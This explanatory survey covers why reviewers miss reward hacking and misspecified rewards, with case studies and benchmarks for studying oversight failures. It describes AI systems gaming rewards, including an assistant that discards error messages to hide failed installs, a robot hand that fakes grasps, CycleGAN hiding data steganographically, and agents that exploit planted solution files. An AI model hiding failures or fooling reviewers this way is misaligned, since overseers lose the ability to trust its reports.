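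Other evidence fits the same pattern. The robotics experts in He and Dragan's study recognised bad driving that seven automatic rules had missed, and most adults know driving well. The radiologists who missed 30 percent of cancers in their normal work show that experts overlook things even in familiar tasks. But neither group was judging a system that had found a rule they didn't know about. A more direct test would mix recordings of the NetHack agent with recordings of agents that really reached the Oracle, show them to experienced players and newcomers, and compare how many false successes each group caught.

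The research on intuition also suggests that reviewers may learn less from experience than they think. Suppose 150 of 1,000 runs contain reward hacking, and a reviewer flags 100 runs, 90 of which colleagues confirm. The reviewer will probably feel skilled, despite having missed 60 of the 150 and detected only 60 percent. The reviewer won't find this out if nobody rechecks the 900 runs that passed. Rechecking a random sample of them would make the feedback more accurate. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say feedback should also be immediate, which is difficult when a single run takes a long time to investigate.

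Confidence is a poor substitute for this feedback. Kahneman and Klein note that people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy and repeats the same fact. A team that saw both the reward and the success rate rise on the Oracle task would have had two encouraging graphs, but both depended on the same faulty check.

Fixed checks can help because they don't vary with the reviewer's mood or attention. In 136 studies that compared expert judgement with simple formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine, the formulas did better in 63, about as well in 65, and worse in 8. But somebody has to decide what to measure. Counting the levels visited works for the Oracle task because people know where the Oracle lives. For the StarCraft agents that left the battlefield, the useful measure was who controlled the units, which nobody would have thought to record without knowing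 that control could change.

People can sometimes learn to judge strategies that machines discover. Go players now study AlphaGo's ideas, and their play has improved. Poker professionals train with programs and have adopted their oversized bets. Both groups could learn because they found out fairly quickly, from the result of each game, whether a strange idea had worked. Reviewers of a system with a misspecified reward can learn in the same way only if they have some measure of success that doesn't come from the reward function.

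## Quantities the reviewer cannot observe

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, measuring success only by having a person compare two video clips at a time and pick the one that looked closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

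Dharna and colleagues point out that the people judging the clips saw the scene from a single viewpoint. From there, a hand in front of an object can look just like a hand around it. The two differ in depth, which a flat picture shows only indirectly. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate without requiring the judges to be more careful.

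The grasping task had few of the other properties that hide errors. The scene was simple, the result was immediate, and everybody knows what grasping is. Unobservable quantities are easy to leave off a list of these properties because most of the others concern a task's size or complexity, and even a small task can depend on something the record doesn't show.

A quantity is unobservable to a reviewer if two runs can differ in it and still leave the same record. Suppose a cleaning robot wipes the kitchen counter with a fresh cloth on Monday, and on Tuesday with a cloth it has just used to mop up raw chicken juice. The camera shows only the counter, and the two recordings are identical. A reviewer who relies on the recordings alone has no basis for judging the runs differently, and more time, expertise or recordings of the same kind wouldn't help. A second camera pointed at the sink would reveal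 the difference, so whether a quantity is observable depends on the record as well as on the task.

By definition, reviewers can't see errors in quantities they can't observe. The open questions are whether training pushes systems towards errors that reviewers can't see, and how often real tasks involve an important quantity that reviewers can't observe.

### The return as it looks to the reviewer

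Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, answer the first question for RLHF with a mathematical model. A reviewer sees an observation of each run, such as a video or a log, and forms a belief about what happened. The belief gives a probability to every run that could have produced that observation. The reviewer then judges the run by its average return under this belief:

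G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | O(τ)) · G(τ′)

Here τ is the run that took place, O(τ) is what the reviewer sees of it, B is the probability the reviewer gives to each possible run τ′, and G is the true return. G_obs is therefore the apparent return. (It resembles the foresight value in RLHS, except that there the unseen thing lies in the future.)

The reviewer can be wrong in two directions:

- The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't.
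- The underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent return, or zero if it doesn't.

The apparent return equals the true return plus the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. A system rewarded in training for its apparent return can thus score higher by doing better work, by making the reviewer overestimate it more, or by making the reviewer underestimate it less. Reducing underestimation can be harmful even though it leaves the reviewer better informed, because showing good work can take more time than it is worth. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser describing last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

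"When Your AIs Deceive You" defines two failures by comparing a policy with the best policy under the true objective. A policy exhibits deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent return are both higher than the best policy's. It exhibits overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

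In their main theorem, Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the best-looking policy must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The best-looking policy has a higher apparent return than the truly best one but a lower true return, so its apparent return minus its true return is larger. That difference equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, so the best-looking policy must have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error or both.

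The theorem assumes that the same run always produces the same observation. It also assumes that reviewers choose between runs by expected return and make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. Finally, it assumes that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy with the highest apparent return. Real reviewers choose less systematically, but Lang and colleagues do not expect that to help.

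The model also assumes that reviewers don't know which policy they are judging. A reviewer who knew the policy and reasoned perfectly could work out its average return without watching any runs, so hiding information from them would achieve nothing. Reviewers misjudge a policy when a quantity is hidden and they guess it wrong.

### Switching off the error messages

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant that installs software while a reviewer reads the log. The assistant first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards, which is worth 10 points if it works and −5 if it fails. The assistant can also add a few characters to the command to discard any error messages. If the installation then fails, the log looks exactly as if the assistant had stopped after the drivers.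 The reviewer would dislike a hidden failure more than an open one, so a hidden failure is worth −6 points instead of −5.

Suppose the installation works half the time, and a reviewer who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant hid a failure. A success brings the total to 11 either way. An open failure brings it to −4, which the reviewer sees. A hidden failure brings it to −5, but the reviewer thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped with 1 point, and so scores the run (1 − 5) / 2 = −2.

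In the table below, the first two columns of figures average over successes and failures. The last two repeat the calculation for an installation that works 10 percent of the time and a reviewer who is 90 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure.

| | True return, 50% success and 50% suspicion | Apparent return | True return, 10% success and 90% suspicion | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
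| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and discard errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, discarding the errors looks a full point better to the reviewer than logging them but is actually half a point worse. Training on the reviewer's choices would therefore teach the assistant to discard the errors, which is deceptive inflation.

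With these rewards, a more suspicious reviewer removes this incentive only by thinking a hidden failure more than five times as likely as an early stop. But such a reviewer also distrusts assistants that have done nothing wrong. In the second case, the installation is so unlikely to work that the assistant should stop after the drivers, but stopping leaves the silent log that the reviewer distrusts. The policy that looks best to the reviewer is to try the installation anyway and log the probable failure, which proves that the assistant isn't hiding one. This overjustification loses 3.5 points.

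If the installation works less than a third of the time, stopping is the right choice, but it won't look best to the reviewer, however suspicious or trusting they are. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, while installing with the errors discarded leaves it only when the installation fails and otherwise shows a success.

### Correcting for the reviewer's beliefs

The training algorithm might be able to account for what reviewers can't see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes treating feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the reviewer believes took place. If a reviewer approves of a clip because they think the robot grasped a ball, the approval should count in favour of grasping balls, not of holding a hand in front of them.

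Lang and colleagues tried a version of this in four simulated settings, two with the CUDA installation and two with a similar task. Ordinary RLHF learned the wrong policy in all four. The corrected method learned the right one in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

The correction can't supply information that the feedback doesn't contain. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had set errors to be discarded, so we can't infer from the reviewer's choices which of the two they would prefer. A reward function that gives an enormous bonus for succeeding with errors set to be discarded would fit every choice the reviewer makes, and a system trained on it would discard errors.

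The method also needs the reviewer's beliefs as numbers. The researchers could supply them because they had invented the reviewer. They prove that small errors in estimating these beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, as long as the feedback would have determined the returns had the estimates been correct. Nobody has yet shown that real reviewers' beliefs can be estimated that accurately for a complicated task.

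### Rating robots by eye

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports how well people judge simulated robots from video. It introduces BIRD, a benchmark for methods in which a language model writes a reward function and revises it based on how the trained policy turns out. Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of these policies and rated how fully each one completed its task. They compared their ratings with each test suite's own score for the same episode.

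| | Correlation between ratings and scores | 95% interval | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons) | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo (simple bodies run, hop or balance) | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (a robot feeds, washes or scratches a person) | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walks or crawls) | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

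For the top and third rows, the first column is a fairly good measure of how much the raters couldn't see. Anyone can see whether a drawer is open, but in Assistax the score depends on whether the robot's tool is at its target and meets a condition on contact force. From the camera's distance, the raters often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the person. They gave the robots the benefit of the doubt, and their average rating was nearly twice the average score.

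One policy learned to scratch an itch and earned at least 75 percent of the reward Assistax provides for the task. At one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on a separate Assistax measure meant to reflect human preferences. The simulator was already calculating the force, so a reviewer who was shown the number could have spotted the problem without any special skill.

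HumanoidBench has the lowest correlation, but there the raters were harsher than the score. Its reward function favors properties such as upright posture and forward speed, and policies scored well by flailing forward in ways the raters didn't accept as walking or crawling. When asked how natural the movement was, the raters gave the lowest possible rating 70 times out of 73, with high confidence every time. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the researchers wrote policies by hand that hopped along facing backwards or rocked on the spot, and these earned comparable rewards. So the raters clearly saw the problem, and the reward function was at fault. The researchers think forward speed is also hard to judge in such a strange gait, which may have lowered the correlation further.

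A low correlation between people's judgments and the scores can't by itself show which are wrong. The direction of the disagreement is more informative, but it isn't proof either.

The study is also small, and the interval for Assistax is so wide that it includes both no relationship and one nearly as strong as Meta-World's. Both raters co-wrote the paper, and although they didn't know which method had produced a clip, they knew the study's purpose. Their completion ratings correlated at 0.83 on the 24 clips they both rated, but this is little reassurance about hidden quantities, because both raters watched the same videos and so lacked the same information.

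People sometimes notice when they can't see enough to judge a clip. The raters set aside 13 ratings for this reason, but an AI judge in the same project scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers discovered this when they looked at the clips, and they rendered them again from a better angle.

### Touch and force

Reviewers often seem to have trouble seeing whether two things have touched. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 recorded attempts by robots from 14 public sources and asked 13 AI models whether each attempt had succeeded. The best model scored 0.77, where guessing would score 0.50. Models were nearly perfect when the movement of an object showed whether the attempt had succeeded, but did little better than guessing when success depended on whether two things had touched. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, where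 a peg might stop just short of its hole, no model scored above 0.60.

When the evidence was unclear, the models leaned towards declaring success. The same kind of optimism causes hidden failures to be rewarded in the installation example. More reasoning didn't correct it, and the models tended to reason for longer on the attempts they got wrong. This could happen because the recordings lacked the necessary information or because the models were bad at picking out small details. Cropping the images to the relevant part raised the best model's score by about two percentage points, so poor attention to detail explains at least a little of the problem. Giving people the same test would have helped to separate the two explanations, but this wasn't done.

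Force is even harder to see than contact. Opening a fridge can take more effort than opening a cupboard, though both doors swing through the same arc. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (Tristram, Killeen and Navab, 2026) tested 13 vision models on videos recorded together with force measurements. A simple readout from the models' internal features could usually detect when a gripper was touching something, but even the best model accounted for at most 17 percent of the variation in force.

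That model tracked force better after the researchers trained it on force measurements, so the videos must contain some information about force. People have spent their lives pushing doors and lifting things, so they may pick up more of that information than models without that training. But a reviewer watching the videos is still estimating a force that a sensor could measure directly.

### A radio and a map

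A scoring system can miss faults that a person with the right equipment can see. For example, the hardware that scored the evolved radio receiver sampled too little of the output to catch its unsteady frequency, which was obvious on an oscilloscope (an instrument that draws a signal as it changes over time). *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, explains that the scoring also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise. Layzell had added this reward because a random arrangement of transistors almost never oscillates, so without it evolution had nothing to build on. The reward favoured amplifiers, including those that picked up stray radio waves.

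In another case, the hidden quantity was in the output people were looking at, but they couldn't see it. CycleGAN trains one neural network to turn aerial photographs into street maps and a second to turn the maps back into photographs. Training minimises a loss, which plays the same role as a reward and is lower when the maps look realistic and the reconstructed photographs match the originals. The designers hoped that the first network would learn to represent what was in the photograph, such as its buildings and roads.

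*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports that photographs reconstructed from maps contained more accurate detail than the maps appeared to hold. One original photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the same area as solid grey, yet the dots reappeared in the right places in the reconstruction. Many photographs, differing in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, could correspond to the same map, so the network reconstructing the photograph must have had a source for these details beyond what was visible in the map.

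The first network had hidden the details needed for the reconstruction in the map, as tiny variations in colour from one pixel to the next. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast, a pattern appeared in areas that had looked empty. They also added random noise to the maps, typically about 3 of the 256 brightness levels. A person would hardly notice this noise, but it altered the reconstructions almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving a map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also ruined the reconstruction.

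Unlike the recording of the kitchen counter, the map contained the evidence, so image processing could reveal it. Even without processing, a reviewer who compared the map with the reconstructed photograph could have become suspicious. Someone who saw only the maps would have had no reason to doubt them.

### What an added instrument can miss

The obvious remedy is to measure the missing quantity. *QT-Opt* (2018) did this for a robot learning to pick objects out of a bin, where the hand could block the view. After each attempt, the arm moved out of the camera's view and the camera photographed the bin. The robot then opened its gripper over the bin, and the camera took a second photograph. If the two photographs differed by more than a set amount, something must have fallen out of the gripper, so the attempt counted as a success.

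When the researchers examined 28 failures that this test recorded for a policy that succeeded 96 percent of the time, they found that 3 were really successes. They suspected that the test could miss small objects. These errors were harmless because they withheld credit from good grasps. Counting failed grasps as successes would matter more, since the policy could learn to produce such grasps, but reviewers can't find those errors by examining recorded failures.

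An instrument can also change the system it measures. In earlier experiments by Layzell, some evolved circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as a path to ground. Another circuit depended on a soldering iron on a nearby bench and stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged the iron. If the researchers had tested these circuits only with their usual equipment in place, every measurement would have been accurate, but they would have wrongly expected the circuits to work elsewhere.

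Measurements are safer if they are not part of the reward. Suppose the designers of the robot hand had put a contact sensor in its fingertips and rewarded the robot whenever the sensor fired. The robot might have learned to press its fingers against the table. If the sensor had only informed the people judging the clips, training would still have given the robot some incentive to mislead them, but it would have had to produce a convincing sensor reading as well as a convincing clip.

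Someone also has to think of the right quantity to measure. Speed is an obvious choice for a running task, and force for a robot that touches patients. BIRD recommends giving such readings to AI judges, which otherwise have to guess them from pictures. The need to test a street map for faint patterns in its grey areas is much less obvious. Chu and colleagues looked for these patterns only after the reconstructions had given them a reason to.

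A team can check whether its reviewers can see a particular failure by staging it. For the robot hand, the team could record some clips of the hand holding the object and others of it hovering in front of the object, then ask people to tell them apart. If people do no better than chance, the team needs another camera before it collects any ratings. The test takes little effort, but it covers only failures the team has already thought of.

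Lang and colleagues mention the option of combining partial observations that are easy to collect with a few complete ones that take more effort. If the cleaning robot used a dirty cloth one day in ten, a person who followed it on 29 randomly chosen days would have about a 95 percent chance of being there when it happened. They might notice the cloth even if they hadn't thought to look for it, which a sensor that measures something else could not do. But they could still miss anything the human eye can't see, such as bacteria on a clean-looking cloth.

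Broad measures of the final outcome, such as whether anyone in the household falls ill, can catch errors that nobody thought to look for. However, the illness may start days after the robot wiped the counter, and the family will probably attribute it to something they ate rather than to the robot's cleaning.

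## How known cases were found, and whether the properties can be told apart

People know about the boat in the lagoon, the robot hand and the evolved radio because somebody noticed the error and wrote it down. Researchers have collected many such cases, which show how people find misspecified rewards in practice but are a poor guide to how often people miss them.

### Three collections of anecdotes

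*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who breed programs or simulated creatures. Digital evolution copies the highest scorers with small random changes, generation after generation, and its scoring rule (the fitness function) serves as the reward function. The organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the accounts are firsthand. Not all of them describe errors, since two of the four categories cover good solutions that nobody expected and resemblances to living things.

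Victoria Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples began in April 2018 with 30 cases, taken from several earlier lists. Anyone could submit more through a form, and by April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60. In one case, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The agent flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna includes only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely poor.

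To find cases for *AI Finds A Way* (August 2026), Dharna and colleagues posted a call on social media and approached researchers who had already told them stories, for example over drinks at a conference. The call asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, especially ones that might look unsafe. Of the 26 anecdotes included, 16 are new and 10 come from interviews, papers and other public accounts.

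The collections aren't independent. Krakovna's list drew on the evolution stories, and Lehman and Krakovna both helped to write *AI Finds A Way*. Some cases, such as the boat and the robot hand, appear in several places but should each be counted only once.

### What gave the errors away

None of the collections records which task properties were present, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on the descriptions.

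| Case | How the error came to light | Properties present |
|---|---|---|
| Boat circles in a lagoon | Watching it | Long horizon |
| StarCraft agents leave the battlefield | Watching them, after rewards had risen | Unfamiliar dynamics |
| Pokémon agent stays by the flowers | Watching where it got stuck | Long horizon, large state space |
| Simulated creatures somersault instead of jumping | Scores nearly ten times higher, then watching | None clearly |
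| Aircraft brake breaks the simulator's arithmetic | Nearly perfect scores too early, then checking the simulator | Unfamiliar dynamics, unobserved quantity |
| Program deletes the files with the right answers | A crowd of perfect scores, then reading the programs | Rare event, unobserved quantity |
| NetHack agent hallucinates the Oracle | Record success rate, then reading the runs | Long records, large state space, unfamiliar dynamics |
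| Minecraft agent collects a phantom table | Failure on later tasks | Delay, long horizon, large state space |
| Evolved circuit works as a radio | An oscilloscope | Unfamiliar dynamics, unobserved quantity |
| Street maps conceal details of photographs | Reconstructions that were too good, then raising the contrast | Unobserved quantity |

The somersaulting creatures come from an experiment by Peter Krcah, who wanted to evolve jumping. Krcah first scored each creature by how high its centre of gravity rose, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then switched to scoring the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. The new top scorers had a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole upwards and fell on their heads, which raised that block high into the air. Their scores were high, but anyone who watched could see that they weren't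 jumping.

Robert Feldt's aircraft brake was harder to diagnose. In 1997 Feldt used digital evolution to design software that would stop planes as they landed on an aircraft carrier. He expected good solutions to take many generations, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The evolved software applied so much force that the number representing it became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated that the plane, the cable and the pilot had suffered no stress.

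In the case of the deleted files, the researchers were evolving repairs for faulty software. They scored each program by comparing its output with the right answers, which they kept in text files. One program deleted those files when it ran. The scoring code then had nothing to compare against, so it gave full marks to that program and all the others, although they were still broken.

In half of these ten cases, a result looked too good before anyone found the fault. That clue works only if someone knows roughly what result is plausible. Feldt expected slow progress and got suspicious, while the StarCraft team expected rewards to rise and at first saw nothing odd when they did. If the brake exploit had improved scores by a few percent in each generation, it might have passed for ordinary progress.

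An unusually bad result can also be a clue. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, evolving the controller for a simulated robot arm took five times as long as before. The researchers watched the arm and discovered that a change to the simulator had disabled its main motor. The arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow round so that the whole robot turned.

Results that look too good can also be genuine. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a program that seemed to have too few rules to do its job. The researchers expected to find a scoring error, but when they tested the program on every possible case, it was correct each time. It saved space by exploiting the order in which the software checked its rules. Mario Krenn assumed that the components available to a search program could entangle photons in at most nine dimensions, but the program found a way to reach ten. It took Krenn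 several days of discussion with a supervisor to work out that the result was sound.

### Errors missing from the collections

An error gets into a collection only if somebody notices it, reports it and persuades an editor to include it. For errors of a given kind, the number in the collection is therefore

C = E · n · r · s

where E is how many such errors occur, n is the share that people notice, r is the share of those that they report, and s is the share of the reports that the editors choose. Anyone who wants to know how well a property hides errors needs n, but a collection supplies only C.

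Suppose 1,000 errors occur in short tasks and 1,000 in long ones. People notice 80 percent of the errors in short tasks and 20 percent of those in long ones, and one in 100 noticed errors is published. A collection of the published cases will contain eight from short tasks and two from long ones. It would contain the same numbers if people noticed every error but short tasks had 800 errors and long tasks had 200. A reader of the collection can't tell which of these happened. And if some property of a task hid errors perfectly, the collection would contain no cases from tasks with that property.

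The other shares vary as well. Lehman and colleagues suggest that researchers seldom publish such failures because surprise seems too subjective for a scientific paper, the failure usually has nothing to do with the research question, and papers tend to describe only the experiments that eventually worked. The failures that do become known are probably the funnier ones, since a boat on fire makes a better story than a penalty set to 0.2 instead of 0.3.

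Lehman and colleagues propose surveying researchers to find out how often their systems surprise them. This would help with r and s because people could report dull cases too, but they couldn't report errors they never noticed. A systematic audit is better because it doesn't rely on designers noticing errors, and the number of rewards tested is known. Knox and colleagues tested published driving rewards this way and found that seven of nine scored a crash higher than staying parked.

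Anecdotes can still refute general claims. The Pokémon agent by the flowers disproves the claim that large state spaces always hide errors, and a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert shows that heavy use doesn't guarantee discovery. An evolved agent found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the score climb by enormous amounts. People had been playing the game for decades, but even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

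Some anecdotes include a small experiment, in which the researchers changed one thing and the problem went away. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The system was meant to collect puzzles covering every combination of skills. The first model began adding comments that listed skills its code didn't involve, and the second model included those skills in its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code. That is decent evidence that the comments were misleading the second model, much as the white lines in the robot hand's scene suggest that missing depth had misled people. But it doesn't show how often reviewers elsewhere are misled in the same way.

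Hindsight can also mislead readers of these collections, because a fault such as a number rolling over to zero seems easy to find once somebody has explained it.

### Planting errors on purpose

If researchers plant an error, they know it is there, so they can count it as a miss when a reviewer doesn't report it. Evans and colleagues did this by adding known cancer cases to a clinic's normal workload. Software testers use the same idea to estimate how many faults remain in a program. Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60 percent, and also find 30 real ones. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, there were about 50 real errors, and about 20 remain.

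Two benchmarks from 2026 plant opportunities for reward hacking, though they use them to test AI agents rather than reviewers. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, took 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship, and gave the language model playing them access to a mock file system. They planted four kinds of hack:

- a hidden file that contains the solution
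- a bug in the game's code, such as a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that lets the player put a larger disk on a smaller one
- a file that reveals the opponent's instructions
- a file whose contents go straight into what the opponent reads on each turn.

A layer of software checks every action and flags any use of these hacks, so there are no judges whose verdicts need to be compared with people's. Each model played three games in a row, and the researchers counted the run as hacked if the model used a planted hack at least once. The average rate of hacked runs across 12 models and the four kinds of hack was 17.2 percent. It was highest for the bugs, at 34.8 percent, and lowest for tampering with what the opponent reads, at 3.8 percent.

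The flags show with certainty what the model did, but they are less certain evidence of what it intended. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak one may trigger a bug by accident. The software also flags only planted hacks, so the method depends on the original game having no other bugs.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) put the shortcut in the data instead. The researchers asked seven AI agents to build programs that predict a number or a label from a table of figures. An agent could score its program on a public test set any number of times. The researchers then scored the final program on a held-out set that the agent never saw, in which the shortcut didn't work.

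One of the three shortcuts can be shown with an invented example, predicting households' electricity use from the weather. Each household also has its own habits, which the weather doesn't reveal. If the same households appear in the training data and the public test, a program can do very well by looking up each household's past use, which is useless for new households. In the second task, the test rows have near-copies in the training data with exactly the same answers. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so a program can get much more than about 50 percent right only by fitting the public answers.

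Overall, 57.1 percent of judgements classed the run as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5 percent for the benchmark's equivalent of the repeated households, 72.5 percent for the near-copies and 16.3 percent for the coin flips. An explicit rule against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent.

Here the researchers did need judges, because a low score on the held-out set doesn't by itself prove that a program used the shortcut. Two language models read the record of each run and agreed on 93.6 percent of runs. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.87 overall but fell to 0.52 on the coin-flip task. Prasad and colleagues report that they also validated the judges against human annotations, but the 93.6 percent measures only agreement between the two models. A third model, from a family that wasn't among the agents, classed 59.5 percent of runs as reward hacking,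 close to the original figure.

The judges also had an easier job than a real reviewer, because their instructions named the shortcut planted in each task and they could see the held-out score. On the coin-flip task, programs they classed as hacks typically lost 25 percentage points of accuracy on the held-out set, compared with half a point for the rest. Prasad and colleagues point out that this gap shows only that the judgements are coherent, because the judges knew those scores when they decided.

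Both teams varied properties of the task, but they measured how often agents hacked, not how likely a person was to notice. In *BAITBENCH*, hacking fell from 70.7 percent with 100 rows of data to 47.9 percent with 100,000. In the text games, models mostly hacked more when the game was harder and less when the hack was harder to find. If burying the solution file deeper makes hacking rarer, reviewers will find fewer hacks even if each one is as easy to recognise as before. To measure detection, researchers would therefore have to show people the same number of hacked runs in each condition.

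### Long tasks bring other properties with them

A robot that looks after a house for a day takes more steps and produces a longer recording than one that wipes a single table. Its job also involves more rooms and objects, more time for delayed consequences to appear, and more areas that no camera covers. If reviewers miss more errors in the house job, any of these differences could be the reason.

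A made-up set of 200 errors shows how misleading this can be. Half come from long tasks and half from short ones. Regardless of task length, reviewers miss 70 percent of the errors that involve a hidden quantity and 20 percent of those that don't.

| | Hidden quantity | Nothing hidden | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | 80 errors, 70% missed | 20 errors, 20% missed | 60% missed |
| Short tasks | 20 errors, 70% missed | 80 errors, 20% missed | 30% missed |

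Length has no effect here on the share of errors people miss. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that length doubles that share, because long tasks more often have a hidden quantity. With ten anecdotes, most of which have two or three of the properties at once, we can't make the comparison within columns that would show that length has no effect.

Some experiments do change one thing and hold the rest steady:

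| Researchers | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues | Distance between food and water | Valid reward functions fell from 83 to 47 percent |
| Diehl | Length of the delay | No detectable difference among nine students |
| Fleck and Mitroff | Rarity of the tools people searched for | Misses rose from 10 to 31 percent when people couldn't correct themselves |
| Liang and colleagues | Whether shoppers knew what they had bought | Satisfaction with the misleading chatbot fell from 3.74 to 2.65 |

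Even these examples are hard to assign to a single property. Moving the food changed how often an agent could collect the reward, not the horizon. The shoppers could have changed their minds because of either delay or a hidden fact. The tool search is the cleanest comparison, but looking for a tool in a picture is very different from reviewing an AI system.

The effects of the other properties are harder to separate. Ratner and colleagues varied how easily a wrong reward function could pass as correct on a map, but did not vary the number of situations. Wen and colleagues gave people a long passage and little time, without varying either. Much of the evidence on unfamiliar dynamics compares professions, but nurses and stock pickers differ in many ways besides how well they know their environment.

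In a 2026 study, Dewis and colleagues varied only how rare a target was, but their participants did a visual search rather than reviewing an AI system. The BIRD raters, in another 2026 study, did watch trained robots, and had trouble when success depended on contact they couldn't see. But the test suites also differ in the robot, the task and the scoring rule, so we can't attribute all of the raters' difficulty to hidden contact.

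### An experiment that could separate them

Testing seven properties in every combination of present and absent would take 2⁷ = 128 kinds of task. Some experimental designs can estimate seven separate effects from only eight combinations, but they work only if the properties don't change one another's effects, and these properties almost certainly do. For example, more time helps a reviewer who has a long record to read, but it doesn't help if the camera never pointed at the dirty cloth. Testing two properties at a time is slower but easier to interpret.

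An experiment could use Wordle runs from the text games in which the model opened the solution file exactly once. Some reviewers would see the record of only the game in which this happened, and others would see a record of ten games that includes it. Half of each group would see the model's file commands and its guesses. The other half would see only the guesses, though a correct guess on the first try might still make them suspicious. The software's flags have already established which runs contain the hack. Reviewers would also need records without a hack, because otherwise someone who flagged every record would appear to be accurate.

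Such a study wouldn't need a huge sample to detect a large effect. If reviewers miss 30 percent of hacks in one condition and 60 percent in another, about 42 independent judgements of hacked runs per condition give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 30 and 40 percent, the same chance requires about 360 per condition. The researchers would also have to vary the time limit separately, to distinguish the effect of length from that of time pressure.

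Wordle would be a poor test of whether people recognise a flaw when they see it, because nearly everyone who sees a player open the answer file will call it cheating. To test the effect of unfamiliar dynamics, researchers would need flaws that look harmless to people who don't know the rules. They could plant only flaws they had thought of, and those may be easier to recognise than the ones a trained system finds on its own.
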